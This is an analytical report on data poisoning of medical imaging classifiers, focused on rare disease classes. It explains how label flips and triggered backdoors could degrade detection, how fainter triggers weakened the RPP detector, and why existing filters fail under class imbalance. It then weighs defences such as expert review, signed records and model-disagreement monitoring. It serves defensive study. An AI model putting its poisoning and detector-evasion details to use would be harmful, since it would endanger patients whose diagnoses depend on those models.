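The benefits of triage have better support from real hospitals. *Impact of AI-Triage on Radiologist Report Turnaround Time* (Thompson, Fergus and colleagues, 2025) reports that after one US hospital introduced triage software, the average time from scan to report for patients with a blood clot in the lung fell from 68.9 to 46.7 minutes during working hours, but didn't change significantly at other times. These averages include both patients the software flagged and those it missed, so they don't show whether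 missed patients waited longer.

How long a patient with a missed bleed waits also depends on the setting. *Implementation of Machine Learning Software on the Radiology Worklist* reports how long head scans waited before a radiologist opened them. Among outpatients, the median was 35 minutes for scans flagged for bleeding and 326 minutes for the rest. In the emergency department, the medians were 14 and 16 minutes. A patient whose bleed the software missed would have waited in the slower queue, although the outpatient gap doesn't measure harm because most unflagged patients had no bleeding.

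A missed patient probably also has more to lose when the software reorders the queue than when it only displays a notification. *Agentic artificial intelligence in radiology workflow* cites a systematic review in which software that reordered the queue reduced turnaround time by 43.7%, compared with 7.6% for software that only displayed a notification. The article lists how to handle missed patients as an open question.

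### When readers follow a wrong output

A doctor who also reads the scan may catch a model's error before it becomes a wrong diagnosis. But people can show automation bias, a tendency to accept automated recommendations despite evidence against them.

The largest effect comes from an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues, described in the review *Augmentation or erosion?*. Twenty-seven radiologists rated 50 mammograms with suggestions they believed came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were correct, to establish trust, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. Inexperienced radiologists rated 79.7% of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was right and 19.8% when it was wrong. For very experienced radiologists, the figures were 82.3% and 45.5%.

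The experimenters invented the suggestions, so the results may not apply to software in routine use. Still, a poisoned model could build trust in much the same way, by diagnosing common diseases correctly for months before a patient with the rare disease arrives.

Other experiments found smaller effects. In *The impact of AI feedback on the accuracy of diagnosis*, participants interpreted X-rays before and after seeing AI feedback. Correct feedback raised their accuracy by 13.4 percentage points, while wrong feedback lowered it by 4.8 points overall and by 9.6 points among students. If the overall figures held for a model that was right about 95% of images, average accuracy would rise by about 12.5 points. A hospital could therefore measure a clear benefit from a poisoned model even if most of the model's errors affected one rare disease.

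*Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), a study of pathologists, reported a rate of about 7% for automation bias "in its purest form". The pathologists were generally reluctant to accept suggestions, right or wrong, that contradicted their first assessment. Time pressure did not make automation bias more frequent, but it may have made its effects more severe. In this study and the X-ray experiment, participants formed an opinion before they saw the AI's answer, which may have protected them.

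The evidence closest to rare diseases concerns abnormalities in unborn babies. In *AI assistance for fetal ultrasound interpretation in a multi-reader study* (Morisset, Logé-Munerel and colleagues, 2026), 13 US physicians checked 750 ultrasound images for eight abnormal findings, each present in about 31 images. With AI assistance, their average sensitivity rose from 54.2% to 88.5% and their specificity from 80.7% to 87.9%. But they agreed with the AI 70% of the time when it missed an abnormality and 76% of the time when it raised a false alarm.

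At that rate of agreement, 21 of the 30 additional missed cases in the example of 10,000 patients would remain undiagnosed, and about 750 of the 990 additional false alarms would become wrong diagnoses. These estimates are rough, because a third of the ultrasound images showed an abnormality, and doctors who expect disease in 1% of patients might reject more false alarms.

Physicians who agreed with a wrong answer from the AI weren't always deferring to it. They missed almost half of the abnormalities without assistance, so they would probably have missed some of the same abnormalities anyway. The analysis of AI errors was also exploratory, and its percentages are not fully consistent, since readers reportedly followed 76% of false alarms and rejected 30%. Several of the researchers work for the company that makes the software.

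### When readers catch the error

Doctors may be more willing to overrule software than a colleague. In *Human–AI interaction in a cancer-enriched double-reading breast screening cohort*, a second reader reviewed an initial opinion from either an AI system or a person. When the initial opinion was wrong, the odds of a correct final decision were about twice as high if that opinion came from the AI. Final accuracy was still lower with the AI (80.8% versus 85.0%) because, at the chosen threshold, the AI had lower specificity than the human first readers.

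*External validation of an artificial intelligence tool for fracture detection in children* tested radiologists on X-rays of children with osteogenesis imperfecta, a rare disease that makes bones fragile. Most of the radiologists disagreed with the AI in 86 instances, and they were right in 76. In those 76, the AI had missed a fracture 52 times and raised a false alarm 24 times.

These results show that experienced readers can correct many errors, but not how many they fail to correct, because the count excludes instances in which most radiologists accepted a wrong answer. Fractures are also familiar to radiologists, even when the disease is rare. A radiologist who has rarely or never seen a condition may have less reason to question a model that misses it.

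AI assistance also made the radiologists agree with one another more often. On a scale where 1 is perfect agreement, their agreement about each child's examination rose from 0.52 to 0.74. In the fetal ultrasound study, agreement rose from 0.26 to 0.72. Much of the increase probably reflects better diagnosis, but closer agreement could weaken the protection that a second reader provides, because two doctors who consult the same poisoned model are more likely to make the same mistake.

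### Is there any documented harm to patients?

A limited search found no documented cases of patients harmed by poisoned imaging data. The detailed accounts of such harm are hypothetical. In Abtahi and colleagues' lung cancer scenario, the missed diagnoses resemble existing inequalities in health care, so they cause no immediate alarm. Investigators discover the poisoning years later, when they review patient records. In another projection, a data-poisoning researcher interviewed by Karolinska Institutet (2026) warned that hospitals may detect a compromised model only after harm has accumulated.

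Experiments have tested some of the steps by which a wrong label could harm a patient. Kulkarni and colleagues showed that omission flips can make a network miss more pneumonia, and the reader studies show that doctors sometimes accept wrong outputs. But the wrong outputs in those studies did not come from poisoned models, and none of these experiments followed patients to see whether their treatment or health suffered.

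Harm from a poisoned rare class could also be spread too thinly for any one hospital to recognise. Suppose a disease affects one in 10,000 scanned patients and a hospital scans 10,000 people a year. If the model's sensitivity fell from 90% to 60%, the hospital would miss about one more case every three years. If 100 such hospitals used the same model, they would miss about 30 more cases a year between them, but few would have more than one of those cases in a year.

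## What protects rare classes from poisoned data?

Harm to a few patients per hospital is hard to notice after deployment, so most defences try to remove bad examples before training, usually by deleting images that look out of place. This works poorly for a rare disease because genuine cases can look as out of place as mislabelled ones.

Small classes also give unreliable statistics. One kind of filter averages the features of all images in a class and deletes the images furthest from that average. In the running example of 100 rare-class and 9,900 common-class images, 30 false-alarm flips would make up 23% of the rare-labelled images and pull the class average 23% of the way towards the flipped images' average. In a class of 5,000, the same 30 flips would pull it by 0.6%. A filter that deleted the most distant 1% of each class would also remove only one of the 130 rare-labelled images.

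### How imbalance affects existing detectors

*RPP* compared 12 existing detectors on CIFAR-10, using ten kinds of trigger. The table shows how four of those detectors and the paper's own method performed against a simple patch trigger. The first figure in each cell is the true-positive rate, the share of poisoned images flagged. The figure in brackets is the false-positive rate, the share of clean images flagged.

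| Detector | Ratio 1 | Ratio 2 | Ratio 100 | Ratio 200 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Confusion Training | 93.9% (8.7%) | 75.1% (12.6%) | 0% (14.0%) | 0% (3.2%) |
| Activation Clustering | 97.8% (2.8%) | 56.1% (16.1%) | 39.2% (0.4%) | 0% (0%) |
| SCALE-UP | 100% (19.3%) | 95.8% (44.0%) | 90.7% (45.3%) | 67.3% (54.1%) |
| IBD-PSC | 99.4% (4.5%) | 95.3% (6.8%) | 85.4% (12.0%) | 51.7% (17.8%) |
| *RPP*'s noise test | 98.5% (5.9%) | 96.7% (3.2%) | 100% (9.2%) | 83.3% (14.3%) |

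Confusion Training, a method for detecting poisoned images, can fail completely when one class dominates the dataset and the attacker has relabelled the poisoned images as that class. The method trains a network on the suspect data together with clean images that have random labels. The random labels disrupt what the network learns about ordinary images but not the link between the trigger and its label, so the poisoned images should be the ones the network still fits well. But when one class dominates, the network predicts that class for nearly everything, so it also fits the clean images of that class well and the poisoned images no longer stand out.

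Activation Clustering splits the images in each class into two groups by their hidden features and treats the smaller group as poisoned. With a handful of poisoned images among thousands of clean ones, the split tends to follow ordinary differences between the clean images. SCALE-UP flags images whose predictions stay the same when their pixel values are multiplied. It still detected most of the poisoned images at a ratio of 100, but it also flagged nearly half of the clean ones, because a network biased towards one class gives consistent predictions for clean images too.

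The decline is large enough to be convincing, but imbalance may not explain all of it. As in the MNIST experiments, the imbalanced datasets were also much smaller. At an imbalance ratio of 100, the dataset had about 5,450 images instead of 50,000. If the poisoning rate was 0.3%, as in several of the paper's other CIFAR-10 tests, only about 16 of those images were poisoned. The experimenters also used the older detectors' recommended settings without adapting them to imbalanced data.

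### Adding noise to find triggers

*RPP* tests each image separately, so it doesn't need reliable statistics for each class. It relies on triggers being robust to noise. A network that has learned a trigger usually keeps predicting the attacker's label when an image containing the trigger becomes noisy, whereas its predictions for clean images tend to shift.

The developer first trains a preliminary network on the suspect dataset and records its probabilities for each image. The developer then adds random noise to the pixels, records the probabilities again and notes the largest change for any class. After three rounds with different noise, the average of these changes is the image's score:

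score = average over noise samples of the largest change in any class probability

Suppose the network gives a clean image a 90% probability of being a mole, and this falls to 55%, 70% and 60% in the three noisy copies. If no other class changes by more, the score is the average of the three drops (0.35, 0.20 and 0.30), or about 0.28. A triggered image whose probability stays within one percentage point of 99% would score no more than 0.01.

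The developer sets the threshold using a small set of images known to be clean. With 100 such images and a target error rate of 5%, the developer takes the sixth-lowest score and flags every training image at or below it. The threshold therefore adapts to a biased network, whose predictions barely change for any image. In the paper's tests, the threshold was around 0.5 for balanced data and 0.001 at an imbalance ratio of 200.

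In theory, these settings should flag at most about 6% of clean images, but at a ratio of 100, the false-positive rate ranged from 3% to 25% across the ten triggers. This may be because the guarantee assumes that the network responds similarly to clean training images and calibration images. The network has trained only on the training images, so its predictions for them may be more confident. When the calibration images had the same class proportions as the training data, the false-positive rate for the simple patch fell from 9.2% to 3.8%, but detection also fell from 100% to 86.1%.

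Those false alarms matter when few images are poisoned. The running example has an imbalance ratio of 99, close to the ratio of 100 in the experiment. If 30 of its images contained a trigger and the method caught them all, a false-positive rate of 9.2% would also flag about 917 clean images. Only about one in 32 flagged images would be poisoned. People could review that many images, but deleting them all could remove some of the rare class's few examples. *RPP* does not report false alarms by class, although it warns that an unrepresentative calibration set could make them uneven. A random calibration set of 100 images from the running example would have a 37% chance of containing no rare cases.

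Detection was weaker for the nine more complex triggers. The method found 52% to 80% of the images containing them at a ratio of 100, and 42% to 76% at a ratio of 200. Some older detectors did better on particular triggers but usually raised more false alarms. Attackers who know about the method can also weaken it. When the experimenters used fainter triggers and poisoned 10% of the data to compensate, detection fell from 99.7% on balanced data to 46.5% at a ratio of 200.

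The method did better when the trigger's target was a rare class, finding 99.9% of the poisoned images at a ratio of 100 with 2.9% false alarms. It also worked fairly well on a naturally imbalanced set of wildlife photographs, where it found 75% to 87% of poisoned images and flagged 11% to 24% of clean ones. None of the datasets was medical.

The method probably can't detect ordinary label flips. A flipped image has no trigger to keep the prediction stable, and if the network has merely memorised the wrong label, noise should easily change the prediction. The image would then get a high score, which the method treats as a sign that it is clean.

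### Comparing an image with its neighbours

Another approach checks whether an image's label agrees with the labels of similar images. *Deep k-NN Defense Against Clean-label Data Poisoning Attacks* (Peri, Gupta and colleagues, 2019) computed features for every training image, found each image's *k* nearest neighbours and deleted the image if its label wasn't the most common among them. On CIFAR-10, this removed 799 of 800 poisoned images and 0.6% of the clean images in one attack, and all 510 poisoned images and 4.3% of the clean images in another.

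Without an adjustment for imbalance, the method would remove a rare class. In the running example, each rare case has only 99 others with the same label, so it would lose any vote among 200 or more neighbours. Peri and colleagues recommend setting *k* to between one and two times the size of the largest class, which here would be at least 9,900 and would make every correctly labelled rare case an outlier.

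One defence copies rare-class images until all classes are the same size, then filters the data for poisoned images. It was tested on 500 images in ten classes, five of them poisoned, while the class that the poison was meant to affect was made smaller. Without copying, the filter began to fail when that class had less than 70% as many images as the others. With copying, it worked almost perfectly at every class size tested.

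However, the poisoned images in this experiment carried the label of a full-sized class, so Peri and colleagues never copied them. The effect of copying on flipped labels would depend on the direction of the flip, as with class balancing. Suppose again that an attacker relabels 30 of the 35 early-stage images as common, and that all 35 are one another's nearest neighbours. In a vote among them, the filter would keep the 30 wrong labels and delete the five correct ones. Copying each rare-labelled image 142 times would turn the five into 710, and the filter would then keep the correct labels and delete the wrong ones.

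The same adjustment also helps false-alarm flips, which give healthy images the rare label. If 30 of 300 similar healthy images are flipped, 76 copies of each flipped image make 2,280 false labels against 270 correct ones. With *k* at 1,000, the filter would delete the correctly labelled images and keep the flipped ones. A *k* of about 9,900 would include enough other healthy images to outvote the copies, but they would also outvote a genuine rare case that didn't resemble the rest of its class.

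Later tests also found that the filter catches much less poison in other settings. In *SAGE*, discussed next, the filter identified between 19 and 219 of 500 poisoned CIFAR-10 images on average, depending on the attack. Most of those attacks still failed, apparently because they don't work without nearly all their poisoned images.

### Learning from a few confirmed examples

The filters above start without any confirmed examples of poison. In *SAGE*, Han, Atefi and colleagues (2026) assume that an investigator has already confirmed a few poisoned images and a few clean ones. They train a network on a separate dataset to place similar images close together, then use it to compare every suspect image with the confirmed examples. They estimate the probability that an image is poisoned by taking a weighted average of the confirmed examples, where poisoned ones count as 1, clean ones count as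 0 and those more similar to the image have more weight. They remove any image that scores 0.5 or more.

Given two poisoned images and two clean images from each of ten classes, the method found at least 480 of 500 poisoned images on average in every clean-label attack without a trigger on CIFAR-10. It removed 769 to 995 images in total, at most 2% of the dataset, and the attacks' success rate fell to 5% or less. The method did worse against four attacks with triggers, which still succeeded 13% to 46% of the time, down from about 90%. It also did worse on a larger set of photographs in 200 classes, where it found only half of the poisoned images.

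The most useful finding for rare diseases is that the method wrongly removed far fewer clean images when Han and colleagues chose the same number of clean examples from every class. It removed roughly 180 to 220 this way, compared with 1,500 to 2,200 when they chose the examples at random. Their classes were all the same size, so random choice would represent the classes much less evenly in an imbalanced dataset. Twenty random images from the running example would include a rare case only 18% of the time, and without one, the method would have no evidence of what a genuine case looks like.

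SAGE is also poorly suited to label flips because its score depends only on the image. A mislabelled early-stage image looks exactly like a correctly labelled one, so SAGE would tend to keep both or delete both. Han and colleagues did not test SAGE on medical images, and they expect it may perform worse on them because its network learned similarity from everyday photographs.

### Friendly noise on chest X-rays

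Liu, Yang and Mirzasoleiman (2022), in *Friendly Noise against Adversarial Noise*, proposed changing the training images instead of removing any. For each image, their method finds the largest disturbance that leaves the network's output nearly unchanged, then adds it along with random noise during training. The added noise is meant to mask the small, precise changes that many clean-label attacks depend on. On everyday photographs, the method blocked several attacks with little loss of accuracy.

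The master's thesis *Detecting Data Poisoning Attacks in Medical Imaging* (Asgar, 2025) applied friendly noise to chest X-rays and found limited test accuracy, possibly because noise that is harmless in a photograph of a truck can hide a faint shadow in a lung. If so, accuracy could fall most for rare findings, because the network has fewer noisy examples to learn them from. The thesis does not report results for rare diseases. Like strong augmentation, friendly noise does not correct wrong labels.

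Asgar's other method does address label flips. It uses features extracted from explanations of a network's predictions to detect whether the network was trained on flipped labels. Its AUROC was 0.86, so it could warn a developer of a problem, but it would not identify the images whose labels were flipped.

In the studies covered here, friendly noise is the only one of these four defences tested on medical data, and none of the experiments included a rare disease class. For ordinary label flips in a rare class, there is a stronger reason to use human review than any of the four.

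### Which flips can experts find?

After 30 false-alarm flips, the running example has 130 rare-labelled images, few enough for an expert to reread. A reader who judged 95% of both groups correctly would find 28 or 29 of the flips and wrongly reject about five real cases. A second reader could then check the rejected images. Rereading may be the most efficient defence discussed here, because it examines 1.3% of the dataset and nearly a quarter of those images are mislabelled.

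Radiologists may do worse on diseases they seldom see. The two who reviewed candidate X-rays for rare findings in CXR-LT 2026 disagreed on a third of the images. Tissue samples or follow-up records would be a better basis for deleting a case than one radiologist's opinion.

Omission flips are much harder to find because only 30 of them lie among 9,930 images with common labels. A random sample of 500 of these images would contain 1.5 flips on average and would have a 21% chance of containing none. An expert who read every image with the same 95% accuracy would find 28 or 29 flips but would also wrongly flag 495 correct labels.

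Experts can check fewer images if the developer ranks those with common labels by a classifier's predicted probability of the rare disease, and the experts review the highest-ranked first. A classifier with 90% sensitivity and 95% specificity would select about 522 images, including 27 of the 30 with flipped labels. The developer should score each image with a model that did not train on it, because a network that has memorised a wrong label will reproduce it.

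A poisoned classifier can still help with this search. In the ideal case, random omission flips lower the scores of diseased images but preserve their ranking. Even when 30 of 35 early-stage images are mislabeled, a clear early-stage case scores about 0.14, well above a clearly healthy image. The search fails if the attacker relabels all 35, because the dataset then has no evidence that the early stage is a disease. Finding those images would require outside information, such as the original pathology reports or a classifier trained elsewhere.

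Experts are least useful against clean-label poisoning, which alters images without changing their labels. Han and colleagues cite a study in which 48 professional annotators inspected images from 16 attacks and missed more than 86% of the clean-label poisoned images.

### Signed records and verified cases

A signed data record makes later changes detectable. When a radiologist labels an image, the software calculates a digital fingerprint of the image and label together and signs it with the radiologist's key. If someone changes the label in storage, the record no longer matches the signed fingerprint. This would expose all 30 flips in either direction, however rare the class, if the attacker acted after the signing and didn't have the key.

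Like other cryptographic checks, a signature does not directly protect against labels that were wrong from the start, but it does show where each label came from. If 25 of 30 suspicious labels came from one account, a reviewer would know to check that account next. Deleting everything from that source could be a mistake, however, because it might remove most of a rare class. For example, removing Vienna's images from HAM10000 would leave only three vascular lesions.

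Developers also need some cases whose diagnoses they have verified independently and kept out of training. These cases can reveal a severe loss of sensitivity, but small test sets often miss a partial loss. The cases must come from a source the attacker couldn't reach. Han and colleagues report that a single poisoned image among 100 supposedly clean ones made one detector perform worse than chance.

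A developer can also use verified cases to reset the decision threshold after random omission flips. With 20 verified cases, the developer could choose a threshold at which the model detects 18 of them. But so few cases would leave the true sensitivity at that threshold uncertain, and setting them aside would remove a fifth of the rare class's 100 training images. The new threshold would not repair the damage from concentrated flips or counter a trigger.

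### Do independent models reveal poisoning?

Abtahi and colleagues propose watching for disagreement between models that differ in design, supplier or age. Their framework, MEDLEY, first records how often the models disagree in normal use, then alerts staff if disagreement rises for one group of patients or one type of decision. For a radiology model, they suggest comparing the current version with the previous two. They describe these configurations as unvalidated and have not measured the cost or the number of false alerts.

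Comparing a new version of a model with the old one may reveal poisoning of a rare disease if the hospital counts disagreements only among patients the old version flagged for that disease. Suppose the two versions normally disagree on 4% of 10,000 patients, or 400, and poisoning makes the new version miss 30 more cases. Total disagreements rise to 430, which is within ordinary variation. Among the 585 patients the old version flagged for the disease, disagreements rise from about 23 to 53.

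The models must also have learned from different data. If two suppliers trained on the same public dataset, their models could have learned the same wrong labels. Suppliers are more likely to share a dataset for a rare disease because there are fewer available. Older versions of a model don't help if their training data was already poisoned.

A related defence divides the training data into separate parts, trains an independent model on each and takes a vote, so each flipped label can affect only one vote. *RPP* reports a test with 50 parts and nine flipped labels, in which the defence could guarantee the correct answer for 56.2% of images on balanced CIFAR-10 data but only 14.8% at an imbalance ratio of 200. The rare classes in the imbalanced dataset had about 25 images each, so at least half of the models would have had no example of a given rare class. In the running example, each model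 would have two rare cases on average.

### Robust averaging between hospitals

Hospitals that train a model together can use robust averaging, which limits the influence of any hospital whose update differs greatly from the others. The server might take the median of the updates instead of the mean, or discard the most extreme ones. This makes sense when most hospitals are honest and have similar patients.

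With a rare disease, the most unusual update may come from the only hospital that has cases. Suppose ten hospitals train a shared model and only one has cases. Its update would add 1 to a weight that helps the model recognise the disease, while the other nine would leave that weight unchanged. The model would learn something if the updates were combined using their mean, which is 0.1, but nothing if they were combined using their median, which is zero. If that hospital is dishonest, the median blocks its false labels but still leaves the model unable to recognise the disease.

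Abtahi and colleagues describe the opposite failure in a hypothetical network of 20 to 50 institutions, where one compromised participant causes the shared model to misclassify rare cancers despite robust averaging. Both failures are possible because the server receives only the updates, and an unusual update could come from a malicious hospital or from one with unusual patients. Testing each update on independently verified cases of the rare disease would be a more direct check, if the hospitals could assemble enough of them.

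### What regulators require

In the United States, section 524B of the Federal Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act has applied since March 2023 to medical devices that contain software and can connect to the internet. Manufacturers seeking authorisation must have a plan for handling security vulnerabilities and processes that give reasonable assurance the device is secure. The law doesn't mention poisoning, but in draft guidance on AI-enabled devices published in January 2025, the Food and Drug Administration lists data poisoning as a threat and asks manufacturers to explain their security controls. Such guidance is not binding.

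The EU AI Act is more explicit. Article 15 requires high-risk AI systems to include, where appropriate, measures that prevent, detect and respond to attacks that manipulate training data or pretrained components. Article 10 requires training, validation and test data to be as free of errors as possible for their purpose. AI in medical devices generally counts as high-risk if the device needs an independent assessment before sale, as most diagnostic imaging software does.

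These duties do not yet apply to medical devices. According to the National Law Review's July 2026 article *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*, amendments that took effect on 27 July postponed the high-risk requirements to 2 August 2028 for AI in products that other EU safety laws already regulate, including medical devices. The EU's Medical Device Regulation already requires manufacturers to consider information security when they develop software, but it does not mention poisoning.

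Neither the AI Act nor the American draft specifies how many verified cases of a rare disease a manufacturer must test. A manufacturer could therefore document extensive security measures and still test too few cases to notice that a model has lost much of its sensitivity to one disease. Abtahi and colleagues argue more broadly that regulators rarely require tests against deliberate attacks.

Privacy law can discourage the checks that would expose poisoning, such as comparing records across patients and hospitals. American and European rules both allow some of this analysis for health care operations or security, but many institutions avoid it because of the compliance risk. That caution is especially harmful for rare diseases, since one hospital may have too few cases to recognise a pattern by itself.
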